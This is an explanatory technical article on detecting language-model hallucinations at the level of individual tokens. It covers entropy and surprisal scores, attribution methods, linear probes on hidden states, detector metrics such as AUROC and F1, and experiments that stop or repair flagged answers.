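# Tracing hallucinations to individual tokens in the input and output of language models

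## What it means to blame a token for a false statement

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They sometimes write things that are false or unsupported by the material they should rest on, which researchers call hallucination. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) use the word for output that is fluent and grammatical but factually wrong or unsupported by outside evidence.

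Obeso, Arditi and colleagues point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) that most detection methods give a single verdict on a sentence or a passage. This is too coarse for a long answer, which can contain a correct date next to an invented name. Token-level methods work on tokens, the words or parts of words that are the smallest units a model handles. They try to find the false tokens in an answer, the token at which the answer went wrong, and the tokens in the prompt that led to the error.

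A constructed example shows why these are separate tasks. A user asks a model, "When did the chemist Ellen Gleditsch win the Nobel Prize?" and the model answers, "She won it in 1927." Gleditsch (1879–1968) was a Norwegian radiochemist who worked with Marie Curie in Paris and measured the half-life of radium. She never won a Nobel Prize, and the archive of nominations for the chemistry prize does not list her.

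### How a model writes

Before a model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a function that turns text into a sequence of whole numbers, each standing for one entry in a fixed vocabulary. A reverse function turns each number back into a fragment of text, and joining the fragments restores the original. Because the mapping runs both ways, a score attached to a token can appear on screen as a highlight over particular letters. A token can be shorter than a word or number. Obeso and colleagues give the example "born in 2002", in which only the last token, "02", may be wrong. For simplicity, we will treat each word of the Gleditsch answer as one token, and the year as one token too.

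Given the question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running it picks one, either at random in proportion to those probabilities or by taking the likeliest, and adds it to the text. The model then computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position, with the new token now part of its input. If x is the question and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

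P(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

In ordinary generation, the model cannot delete a token it has already written. Once "won" is in the answer, every later token depends on it, though the model can still add a correction afterwards ("in fact, she never did").

These probabilities are estimates of which token is likely to come next, so they are at best an indirect guide to confidence in the facts. After "She won it", the token "in" may be almost certain even though no prize exists. After "She won it in", the probability may be spread over dozens of years (researchers measure this spread as entropy), but it can also be spread widely after a true sentence that has many good continuations.

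### False to the world, false to the source

To call a token false, we need something to check it against, usually either the facts about the world or a supplied document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguished factuality, which concerns world knowledge, from faithfulness, which concerns the source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) applied this distinction to large language models and named the two errors "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination".

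The Gleditsch answer is factually wrong. If the user had also pasted in a biography containing the false claim that she won the prize in 1927, the same five words would still be factually wrong, but they would be faithful to the source. If the biography were accurate, they would be both factually wrong and unfaithful to the source.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that both kinds are one phenomenon with different settings. The settings, which whoever builds a test has to specify, are what counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those settings. In one of their examples, the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and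 has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while someone who works on general question answering might not.

Experiments differ in how they label claims that nobody can verify. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown, and only a false claim makes an output a hallucination. Obeso and colleagues had a model with web search check names and dates, and they counted an item as hallucinated if the search found insufficient information about it, so a real but obscure person can be labeled hallucinated. This looser rule is probably safer for a warning system, but it means "hallucinated" can refer to different properties in different experiments.

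A new model can also improve on one kind and not the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 model, reports that the model misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier user messages significantly less than previous models did. It showed no such improvement on factual questions answered from memory. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Its score for right minus wrong answers was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, within the margin of error.

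### Three questions about one wrong answer

Suppose a model writes "She won it in 1927" about a woman who never won it. There is a good case for marking "won it in 1927" as one hallucinated span, meaning an unbroken run of false or unsupported tokens. A fact-checker looking for wrong details would mark only "1927", but no other year would make the sentence true.

Another question is which output token settled the error. The model could still have continued with "never won one" after "She", but once it had written "She won", a year was almost bound to follow. One way to check would be to cut the answer off after each token and have the model finish it many times. If 60 of 100 continuations from "She" denied the prize and only 2 of 100 from "She won" did (invented figures), then "won" settled the error, three tokens before the date.

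The likely trigger in the input is "win the Nobel Prize", which presupposes that she won. A trigger is an input token, or a combination of tokens, whose presence makes a particular hallucination more likely. It need not be false in itself, and no single word in this phrase is false.

So the example has three different things to blame, but other false statements may have only one. Gleditsch became a professor at Oslo in 1929. If a model were asked for that year and answered "She became professor in 1927", the date would be both the false token and the place where the answer went wrong, and the question would contain no false premise.

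False premises matter outside constructed examples. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They worded each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. The models, current in December 2025, included GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Qwen 3 32B. Even when the models wrote out reasoning before answering, they failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, and 37–70% under the most insistent wording. The claim stays the same across the five wordings, so the extra failures must come from the wording. But we can't attribute all of them to the premise, because the most insistent versions also change the task from answering a question to writing an article.

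The same researchers read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 82% of those uncertain cases, it made small errors while gathering evidence and carried them through to a confident wrong conclusion. This is consistent with an early turning point followed by a later false statement, but doesn't prove it, because a model already heading towards agreement could also produce small errors along the way. Reading the transcript can't distinguish between the two explanations.

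*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) reports a similar link between premise and error. Models answered questions about a neighbourhood from a written brief, and some questions contained a trap, such as the false premise that there were supermarkets nearby. In Chicago, the models that resisted the trap (Qwen3 and Gemma-4) hallucinated in 0–2.1% of their claims, compared with 9–16% for those that fell for it (Gemma-3 and Llama). In Hanoi, almost every model fell for the trap, but hallucination stayed near zero. The models defended the premise by misreading the brief, which the scoring counted as a different type of mistake. Checking only hallucinated output would therefore miss the effect of the false premise in Hanoi.

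Not every unsupported premise has this effect. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found that models adopted premises they could use for their task, but not equally coherent and equally unsupported premises that were of no use. "Win the Nobel Prize" is very usable because the model only has to supply a year.

### Why anyone wants token-level answers

One use of token-level scores is to warn of errors while the model is still writing. A system could flag "1927" as soon as it appears, or stop the answer there. Fact-checking systems such as SAFE and FActScore work on finished text, which they break into claims and look up one by one. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches.

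To correct the error, software has to do more than delete "1927" and have the model try again from that point. The model would probably produce another year, so the software has to go back to "won". Diagnosing the error mostly means examining the input. A developer who knows that the false premise triggered the error can test other questions with false premises, but one who knows only that the date was wrong might add more dates to the training data, which wouldn't help, because the prize doesn't exist.

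### Hidden states, attention and attribution

Some token-level methods use only the text or the output probabilities. Others use the model's internal computations. The model processes its input in a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long, called that token's hidden state. The hidden state for "won" reflects both the word itself and information the model has computed from the words before it. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of a token from its hidden state, such as whether the token belongs to an invented name.

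Information travels between tokens through attention. At each layer, the model updates a token's hidden state with a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it. The model computes these attention weights afresh for every input. Attention lets "Gleditsch", "Nobel" and the model's own earlier "won" affect the choice of "1927".

An attribution is a set of numbers saying how much each input token contributed to a chosen piece of output. There are three common ways to compute one:

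- **Remove a token.** Delete or mask one input token, run the model again, and record how far the probability of the chosen output falls.
- **Take a gradient.** Calculate how fast that probability would change if the numbers representing an input token shifted very slightly.
- **Read the attention weights.** Look up how much weight the model gave each input token while computing the output. A large weight shows where the model drew information from, which is not the same as what the information did.

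All three need a target, and the choice of target can change which token gets blamed. An attribution for "1927" might well point to "When", since that word calls for a date, or to the model's own "won", which is part of the input by then. An attribution for "won" is more likely to identify the question's premise. Even then, removing one token at a time can miss it, because the question still implies that Gleditsch won the prize when "Nobel" is removed.

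Hidden states, gradients and attention weights are available only to someone who can run the model themselves, so much of this research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. As a result, its findings often come from models smaller or older than the best available at the time.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each output token a token score, which should be higher when the token is more likely to belong to a hallucinated span. To highlight tokens, someone picks a threshold and flags every token that scores above it. Here are invented scores for the Gleditsch answer, with the two ways of labelling it.

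| Token | Score | Narrow label | Wide label |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.25 | sound | sound |
| won | 0.40 | sound | false |
| it | 0.20 | sound | false |
| in | 0.30 | sound | false |
| 1927 | 0.90 | false | false |

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are false. Recall is the share of false tokens that the detector flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only "1927". Against the narrow label, precision, recall and F1 are all 1. Against the wide label, precision is still 1, but recall is 0.25 and F1 drops to 0.4.

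Lowering the threshold to 0.35 adds "won" to the flagged tokens. Against the narrow label, precision falls to one half and recall stays at 1. Against the wide label, precision stays at 1 and recall rises to one half. F1 is now about 0.67 for both labels.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not need a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false token scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Under the narrow label, "1927" scores higher than all four sound tokens, so AUROC is 1. Under the wide label, the only sound token is "She", at 0.25, and three of the four false tokens score higher, so AUROC is 0.75. The detector is the same in all these calculations, so a score means little unless the reader knows how the annotators drew their spans, and annotators often disagree.

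A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms, because false tokens are usually rare. If 10 of 1,000 tokens are false, a detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would typically have an AUROC above 0.9. But it would flag about 59 tokens to find those 9, a precision of roughly 15%, so most of the highlights a reader saw would be false alarms.

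## Token entropy in document-based answers: the first false token stands out

The token scores that require the least extra computation come from the next-token probabilities, which the model already produces. A detector can turn these probabilities into a score without looking up facts or training a classifier.

### Probability, surprisal and entropy

Let pᵢ(v) be the probability that the model gives to vocabulary entry v at output position i, given the question and all the tokens before that position. If the software then picks token tᵢ, the surprisal of that token is

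surprisal = −log pᵢ(tᵢ)

Entropy is the average surprisal over everything the model could have written at that position, with each option weighted by its probability:

Hᵢ = −Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)

Both are measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. Suppose that after "She won it", the model gives "in" a probability of 0.97 and three other words 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.97 × 0.03 + 3 × 0.01 × 4.61, or about 0.17 nats. If the model then gives four different years a probability of 0.25 each after "She won it in", the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 1.39, or 1.39 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely options, about 1.2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

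Unlike entropy, surprisal depends on which token the software picks. If the software had picked one of the words with a 1% probability after "She won it", the surprisal would have been 4.6 nats, even though the entropy at that position was only 0.17 nats.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect high entropy in hallucinations. When a model's training data supports an answer well, the context leaves only a few plausible next tokens, but when that support is weak, the probability spreads over more tokens. Detectors usually average entropy or surprisal over the whole answer, which hides where in the answer they rise.

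Calculating exact entropy requires the probability of every possible next token, but commercial services often return only the few most likely tokens' probabilities, if any. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) estimates entropy from those few probabilities. It also derives a risk score for each token, which software could display while the model is still writing.

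### Answers with the unsupported words marked

To test whether entropy rises at false tokens, researchers need text with those tokens marked. For *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues hired annotators to mark them in 17,790 answers. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and puts them in the prompt. Six models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) answered everyday questions from three short passages each, described restaurants and nightlife venues from business records and customer reviews, and summarized news articles.

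Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated spans in each answer, and answers on which they differed considerably received a third review. The annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on the spans. About 43% of the answers had at least one marked span.

The annotators were checking faithfulness to the documents, so they marked information that the documents didn't mention, even if it might well be true. For example, they marked the name of a local officer that the news article had left out.

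The first token of a span marked as hallucinated is not always the first false word. In one example, according to the source, 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's recommendation was "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and Niu and colleagues show that whole phrase as the hallucinated span. Its first token, "between", would also have appeared in a correct answer, and the first wrong number, 20, comes just after it.

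### The signal fades after one token

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used these annotations to measure how entropy changes inside a span. They needed each model's probabilities for its own answers, so they could use only the four open-weight models: Llama 2 chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. The median span was six to eight tokens long, depending on the model. They compared sound tokens with the tokens at each of the first nine positions in a span.

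For first tokens, entropy reached an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, its AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, which is chance level. Snel and Oh also tried the probability of the chosen token and several statistics of the raw scores behind the probabilities. None of them worked reliably at every position.

A single AUROC for all false tokens would hide this pattern. If the AUROC in a seven-token span is 0.8 for the first token and, say, 0.52 for each of the other six, the average is 0.56. A reader who saw only that figure would probably dismiss entropy altogether.

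Snel and Oh seem to have reported the number of answers containing a hallucination as the number of hallucinated spans. They list between 1,395 and 1,953 spans per model, which are exactly RAGTruth's counts of such answers. RAGTruth has between 2,608 and 3,799 spans for the same four models, so it is unclear whether the analysis covered every span. Such a mistake is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 0.8 and 0.5, which appeared in all four models.

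Snel and Oh also computed AUROC within single answers, comparing the false tokens only with sound tokens from the same answer. The averages followed the same trend, but the AUROC for first false tokens varied heavily from one answer to the next, and this variation matters more than the averages for anyone building a warning system.

Even a steady 0.8 would leave many false alarms, because on average a fifth of the sound tokens would score higher than the first false one. In a 150-token answer with one seven-token false span, about 29 sound tokens would rank above the first false token.

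Two later experiments found a similar jump. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) aligned 1,136 spans at their starting points and found that average entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66, which is roughly equivalent to going from three equally likely options to five. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) examined models reasoning about images. Entropy rose by an average of 0.245 at the first hallucinated token, then dropped sharply at the next token. At randomly chosen tokens in correct answers, the average rise was 0.012.

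### Why the later tokens look sound

Suppose a news article mentions an unnamed physicist, and a model writes "Albert Einstein" in its summary. Before "Albert", many names are plausible, and nothing in the article favors one over another. Once "Albert" has been generated, "Einstein" is almost certain to follow, although the article supports it no better. Each token's probability depends on the earlier output, including the false part, so entropy measures only the uncertainty that remains.

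This is probably the main reason for the drop, though Snel and Oh didn't test it separately. If this explanation is right, entropy should stay high throughout an invented phone number, because each digit is little help in predicting the next.

Some of the 0.8 may arise because entropy is high wherever a new piece of information begins, whether it is true or false. Annotators often start a span at such a point, while sound tokens include many easy ones, such as "of" or the second half of a long word. Snel and Oh checked sound tokens at different positions in the answer, but they didn't compare false names and dates with the first tokens of true ones. The comparison with random tokens in the image experiment has the same weakness.

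Results for labelled names and facts suggest that this is a serious concern. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a dataset built from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The text is divided into 18,785 "entities", short units averaging 1.63 words. GPT-4o labelled each entity from an existing list of checked facts, and the researchers corrected its labels. About 15% of the entities were hallucinated.

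Entropy computed with Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, and averaged over each unit gave an AUROC of 0.57. At the best threshold, precision was 0.17 and recall was 0.86, for an F1 of 0.28. Flagging every unit in every biography would have given an F1 of 0.26.

This tests Snel and Oh's finding only indirectly, because the biographies are about facts in the world rather than supplied documents, and the entropy came from models that hadn't written the text. A model reading a text can have high entropy at different tokens than the model that wrote it. But the weak result held across 17 open-weight models, with entropy scoring between 0.54 and 0.66, and Llama 3 70B did no better than the 8B version.

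The position of errors also makes surprisal less reliable for detecting them. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. But models tend to become more confident as a sentence goes on, so surprisal raises false alarms early and misses errors late.

### Unsure of the wording, sure of the error

Entropy can be high even when the answer contains no error. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer. A model that puts all its probability on that price, split equally between the two versions, has an entropy of 0.69 nats at the point where they diverge. Longer answers can be worded in many more ways. When Liang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small 2024 model, an opinion question, it spread its probability over many phrasings of the same stance.

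The opposite failure, low entropy when the model is wrong, is harder to deal with. In one RAGTruth answer, a Llama 2 model explained how to hard-boil eggs in an oven at 300 °F for 15 to 20 minutes. The supplied passages described boiling and never mentioned an oven. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Lowest Span Confidence* that this answer was among the most confident 1% of its group. The model had perhaps seen similar recipes in training. Its probabilities depend on both its training and the prompt, so they can be high for a statement that the documents don't support.

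### Weighting tokens by meaning

Several scores try to correct for harmless uncertainty about wording. Yeh and colleagues tested three of them on their labelled biographies.

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) takes the ten likeliest alternatives at a position. A second model sorts them into those that preserve the meaning of what the model wrote and those that contradict it. The score is

−log (probability of same-meaning options ÷ probability of same-meaning and contradicting options)

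If "10" and "$" both lead to the same price, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0, as it should be.

Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) multiplies a token's surprisal by how much the sentence's meaning changes when the token is deleted, as measured by another model. This lowers the scores of words like "the", but it can also lower the scores of names. Deleting either word from "Santa Cruz" hardly changed the measured meaning of the sentence, so both words got low scores.

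Focus scores only keywords, such as nouns and names. It adjusts the probabilities for how common each word is, then adds surprisal to a term based on entropy. It then adds 0.9 times the average score of earlier tokens, weighted by the model's attention. This last step addresses the fading signal directly, because some of the uncertainty at "Albert" carries over to "Einstein".

| Score (Llama 3 8B) | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
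|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Precision, recall and F1 are for the threshold that gave each score its best F1. For CCP, that meant flagging everything.

The AUROC for Focus probably overstates how well it detects false tokens. The dataset counts neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct, and Focus gives them a score of zero, which raises its AUROC without any judgement about facts. Focus raised many false alarms on names, and it highlighted the film title "A Bronx Tale" where the biography had it right. Because it carries uncertainty forward, it can also give a true detail a higher score when an earlier detail was uncertain.

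### Comparing samples and scoring longer pieces

Another approach is to run the model several times and see whether its confidence changes. Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, generated three answers to each question and compared the log-probabilities at each position t:

Varₜ = (1/n) Σⱼ (log pₜ⁽ʲ⁾ − μₜ)²

Here n is 3, pₜ⁽ʲ⁾ is the probability of the token that answer j has at position t, and μₜ is the mean of the three log-probabilities. The method flags a position if the variance is above 0.5. Log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.2 and −2.0 give a variance of 0.76, so the method would flag that position. But three values of −2.0 give a variance of zero, even though the model gave each chosen token a probability of only about 14%. The formula also lines up tokens by position alone. If one answer begins "She never won" and another "Gleditsch did not",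 it compares "never" with "did".

On 100 questions that couldn't be answered from the supplied passage, the method flagged 72% of tokens from GPT-Neo 125M, 65% from Falcon 1B and 27% from Mistral 7B, all small, old models. These percentages are the shares of tokens above the threshold, but Kumar calls them hallucination rates and concludes that larger models are more reliable. Kumar didn't compare the flagged tokens with labelled errors, so the experiment can't show whether the method finds hallucinations.

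Qiao and colleagues need only one answer. Their score averages the token probabilities within each word, then averages each pair of neighboring words, and keeps the lowest pair:

score = −log minₖ ((qₖ + qₖ₊₁) / 2)

where qₖ is the average for word k. Using pairs keeps a single rare but correct word from dominating. On four sets of mostly short answers to questions, this separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of about 0.79. MARS, which weights words with a trained model of their importance, averaged about 0.65 on the same answers.

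The score did much worse on RAGTruth, where the answers are longer. Across 899 answers from Llama 2 7B and 13B, its AUROC for detecting an answer with a hallucination was 0.59. In the 411 answers that contained one, the lowest pair overlapped a marked span only 14% of the time, and the least likely token fell inside one only 1% of the time. This is compatible with Snel and Oh's result, because a long answer contains many correct tokens, any of which could be the most surprising one.

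When the method worked, it could be quite precise. One answer included the claim "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", whereas in the source, India opposed American involvement. The lowest pair was "opposed Indian". But in the answer about baking eggs, the lowest pair was "Based on", which had nothing to do with the error.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, go beyond output probabilities. They train a small network to read a model's hidden states, find each span that makes a factual claim, and score it. To make the training labels, they generate 20 more answers to the same question. Another model judges whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The label is

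contradicting answers ÷ (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

After training, the network needs only the original answer. On five models, four from the 2025 Qwen3 family plus Mistral 7B, it predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94. Token entropy averaged over the same spans had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.60. Averaging puts entropy at a disadvantage if most of the signal is in the first token.

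The labels measure disagreement between answers, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that the network detects falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues therefore had five people check 2,000 spans from Qwen3 14B, and 18.6% were wrong. Discarding the 20% of spans that the network scored as most uncertain reduced the error rate among the rest to 10.5%. Using averaged entropy to choose which 20% to discard reduced it to 15.2%.

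The network seems to find more real errors than entropy does, but its labels miss errors that the model makes consistently. If a model repeats the same false claim in all 20 answers, the label is zero, and the network learns to treat that claim as certain.

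## Probes that flag invented names and dates as they are written

A detector trained on labels from web searches can learn to flag a wrong date even if the model gives the same date every time. Obeso and colleagues used such labels to train probes that score each token as soon as the model writes it.

### Labelling names, dates and citations

The claims that fact-checking systems look up don't correspond directly to tokens. From the sentence "Gleditsch, who had worked in Paris, became a professor at Oslo in 1929", such a system might extract the claim "Gleditsch became a professor in 1929". That claim is easy to look up, but its wording no longer matches the sequence of tokens that the model wrote.

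Obeso and colleagues therefore labelled entities, in which they include people, organizations, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity such as "1929" starts and ends at specific tokens, so a probe can score it as soon as it appears.

LongFact++ is a set of prompts designed to produce text with many entities. It is about ten times the size of LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts. The prompts in LongFact++ cover narrow topics, notable people, landmark court cases and research with references, and each asks for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible. Models probably make more errors under that instruction than in ordinary use.

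Claude Sonnet 4, a May 2025 model, extracted the entities from each answer and searched the web for evidence on them. It labelled each one as supported or not, and unverifiable entities again counted as hallucinated. An entity had to be correct in its sentence, so a real person in the wrong role counted as an error.

The labeller sometimes hallucinated too. In one case it flagged a $5 million investment in Facebook by Accel Partners, though the answer had not mentioned it. Software therefore discarded any entity that didn't match the answer word for word. Each remaining entity's tokens took its label, and tokens outside all entities counted as sound.

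Labelling one long answer cost about $0.70, so labelling the roughly 22,000 in the training set cost about $15,000. Half of the labelled entities were five tokens or shorter, but some were whole clauses, often because the error was in the relation between two real names.

### From a hidden state to a score

The simpler of the two probes is linear. For token i, it takes the hidden state hᵢ from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and computes

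pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, and b is a constant. Training sets both. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so that pᵢ can serve as the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. The model has to compute hᵢ anyway, so the score adds almost no computation.

The other version of the probe adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices that adjust the model's layers. These can make errors easier to detect from the hidden states, but they also change the text the model generates.

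Probes are usually trained with binary cross-entropy (BCE), which gives a penalty of −log p for an item labelled false and −log(1 − p) for an item labelled correct, where p is the probe's estimated probability that the item is false. Applying BCE to every token causes a problem when the labelled span is longer than the error. In "born in 2002", for example, only "02" may be wrong, but BCE also penalizes the probe for giving the other tokens low scores.

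In a hypothetical example, the probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. These scores are sensible, but the per-token penalties add up to 8.4, nearly all from the low scores on the three harmless tokens. If the penalty applies only to the highest score in the span, it is −log 0.90, or about 0.11.

Obeso and colleagues combine the two penalties:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ)

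The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over all labelled spans. A label y is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for sound. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because otherwise the many easy background tokens would dominate. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first. Later, a hallucinated span needs only one high-scoring token, while a sound span still needs low scores throughout.

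The same span-maximum rule applies in testing, so an entity's score is the highest score of any token in it. A probe can therefore do well in the test even if it highlights only one token of a long false phrase. The labeller also supplies the entity boundaries, so a high score on a word outside them doesn't count as a false alarm.

### Results on long answers, trivia and mathematics

The largest model tested was Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024. The table gives AUROC for four kinds of text. One comparison method, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. For a long answer, software cuts the text off just before an entity, has the model continue it ten times, groups the continuations by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

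| Score (Llama 3.3 70B) | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) | MATH (solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

On LongFact, the probe with adapters found 72% of the hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. The linear probe found 65%, and entropy found 30%. In a hypothetical answer with 60 entities, 10 of them false, the probe with adapters would catch about seven errors and raise about five false alarms.

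The trivia test is easier than it looks because Obeso and colleagues removed borderline cases, keeping only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times. On these questions, plain entropy did slightly better than the linear probe for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B (0.94 against 0.92).

The mathematics result is more surprising, because the probes weren't trained on labelled solutions. Solutions have no entities to score, so each one was given the score of its highest-scoring token. With an AUROC of 0.88, the probe can tell wrong solutions from right ones fairly well, but the highest-scoring token isn't necessarily where the mistake was.

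Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, losing less than 0.05 AUROC compared with probes trained on short answers. Probes trained on short answers lost about 0.10 on long ones, and training on more short examples didn't close the gap. This is inconvenient because short answers take much less work to label.

The adapters can also make the model's answers worse, which the table doesn't show. With the default settings on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 rated the adapted model's answers above the original's in only 34% of comparisons, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. Adding a strong penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities removed both losses and lowered AUROC on LongFact only from 0.894 to 0.890.

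### What errors in the labels do to the scores

Obeso and colleagues checked the labels by having a person who couldn't see them search the web for 50 randomly chosen entities. The person agreed with the labeller on 84% of the entities, but with a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

In a larger check, a model reworded passages from Wikipedia and planted 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes. The labeller found 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

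The labeller missed errors only when it didn't extract them as entities, and it labelled every error it did extract as false. In training, the missed errors count as correct background text, which wrongly teaches the probe to treat them as correct, though with a tenth of the weight of a labelled token. Testing excludes them, so the 72% recall is measured only on errors that the labeller found.

Wrong flags lower AUROC more. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 entities, 200 of them false, the labeller would flag 161 false entities and 126 true ones at the rates in the audit, so 44% of the flagged entities would be true. A perfect detector would rank those 126 no higher than other true entities, so its measured AUROC would be only about 0.78.

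The actual probe scored 0.90, so this calculation must be wrong somewhere. The labels may be more accurate on real answers than in the audit, or false entities may be far more common than one in five. The probe may also have learned to predict some of the labeller's mistakes. A real but obscure person rarely appears on the web or in a model's training data. The search then finds nothing, the probe gives a high score, and the test counts a false alarm as a success. Shared errors like this raise the measured score, unlike random labelling errors, which lower it.

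Relabelling 224 answers with the stronger Claude Opus 4 only raised the AUROC of the Llama 3.3 70B probe from 0.933 to 0.941. This is mildly reassuring, but two models from the same company with the same search tool could easily make the same mistakes.

### Stopping the answer, or repairing it

Obeso and colleagues also tried using the scores while models were answering short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. As soon as any token scored above a threshold, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement that the model didn't know.

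At a threshold of 0.5, the share of questions that Llama 3.3 70B attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Multiplying these figures gives the outcome per 100 questions:

| Llama 3.3 70B, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With the probe | 10 | 9 | 81 |

The probe removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers, but also over half of the right ones. The tradeoff was worse for weaker models. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 11.3%, so nearly nine in ten of its remaining answers were still wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider the method impractical at this level of reliability.

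Stopping a long answer because of one doubtful date is a crude response. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire instead had Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 model, reconsider the flagged detail. They used the LongFact++ prompts.

Their system uses two probes, one that finds where each entity begins and ends and one that predicts whether the entity is hallucinated. The first probe replaces the labeller used in the earlier test, since no labeller marks the boundaries in live use. With boundaries from the labeller, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94. With boundaries from the first probe, and at a fixed threshold, 85% of its flags were correct and it detected 56% of the hallucinations.

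When a probe flags a detail, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it. Prasad and colleagues trained the model to do this by reinforcement learning, using two more probes to supply the reward. In the best setup, hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model. Only 13 percentage points of that came from repairing the flagged details. Another 10 came from the model hallucinating less after training, and 35 from leaving the corrections in the text, where they seemed to reduce hallucinations in what the model wrote next.

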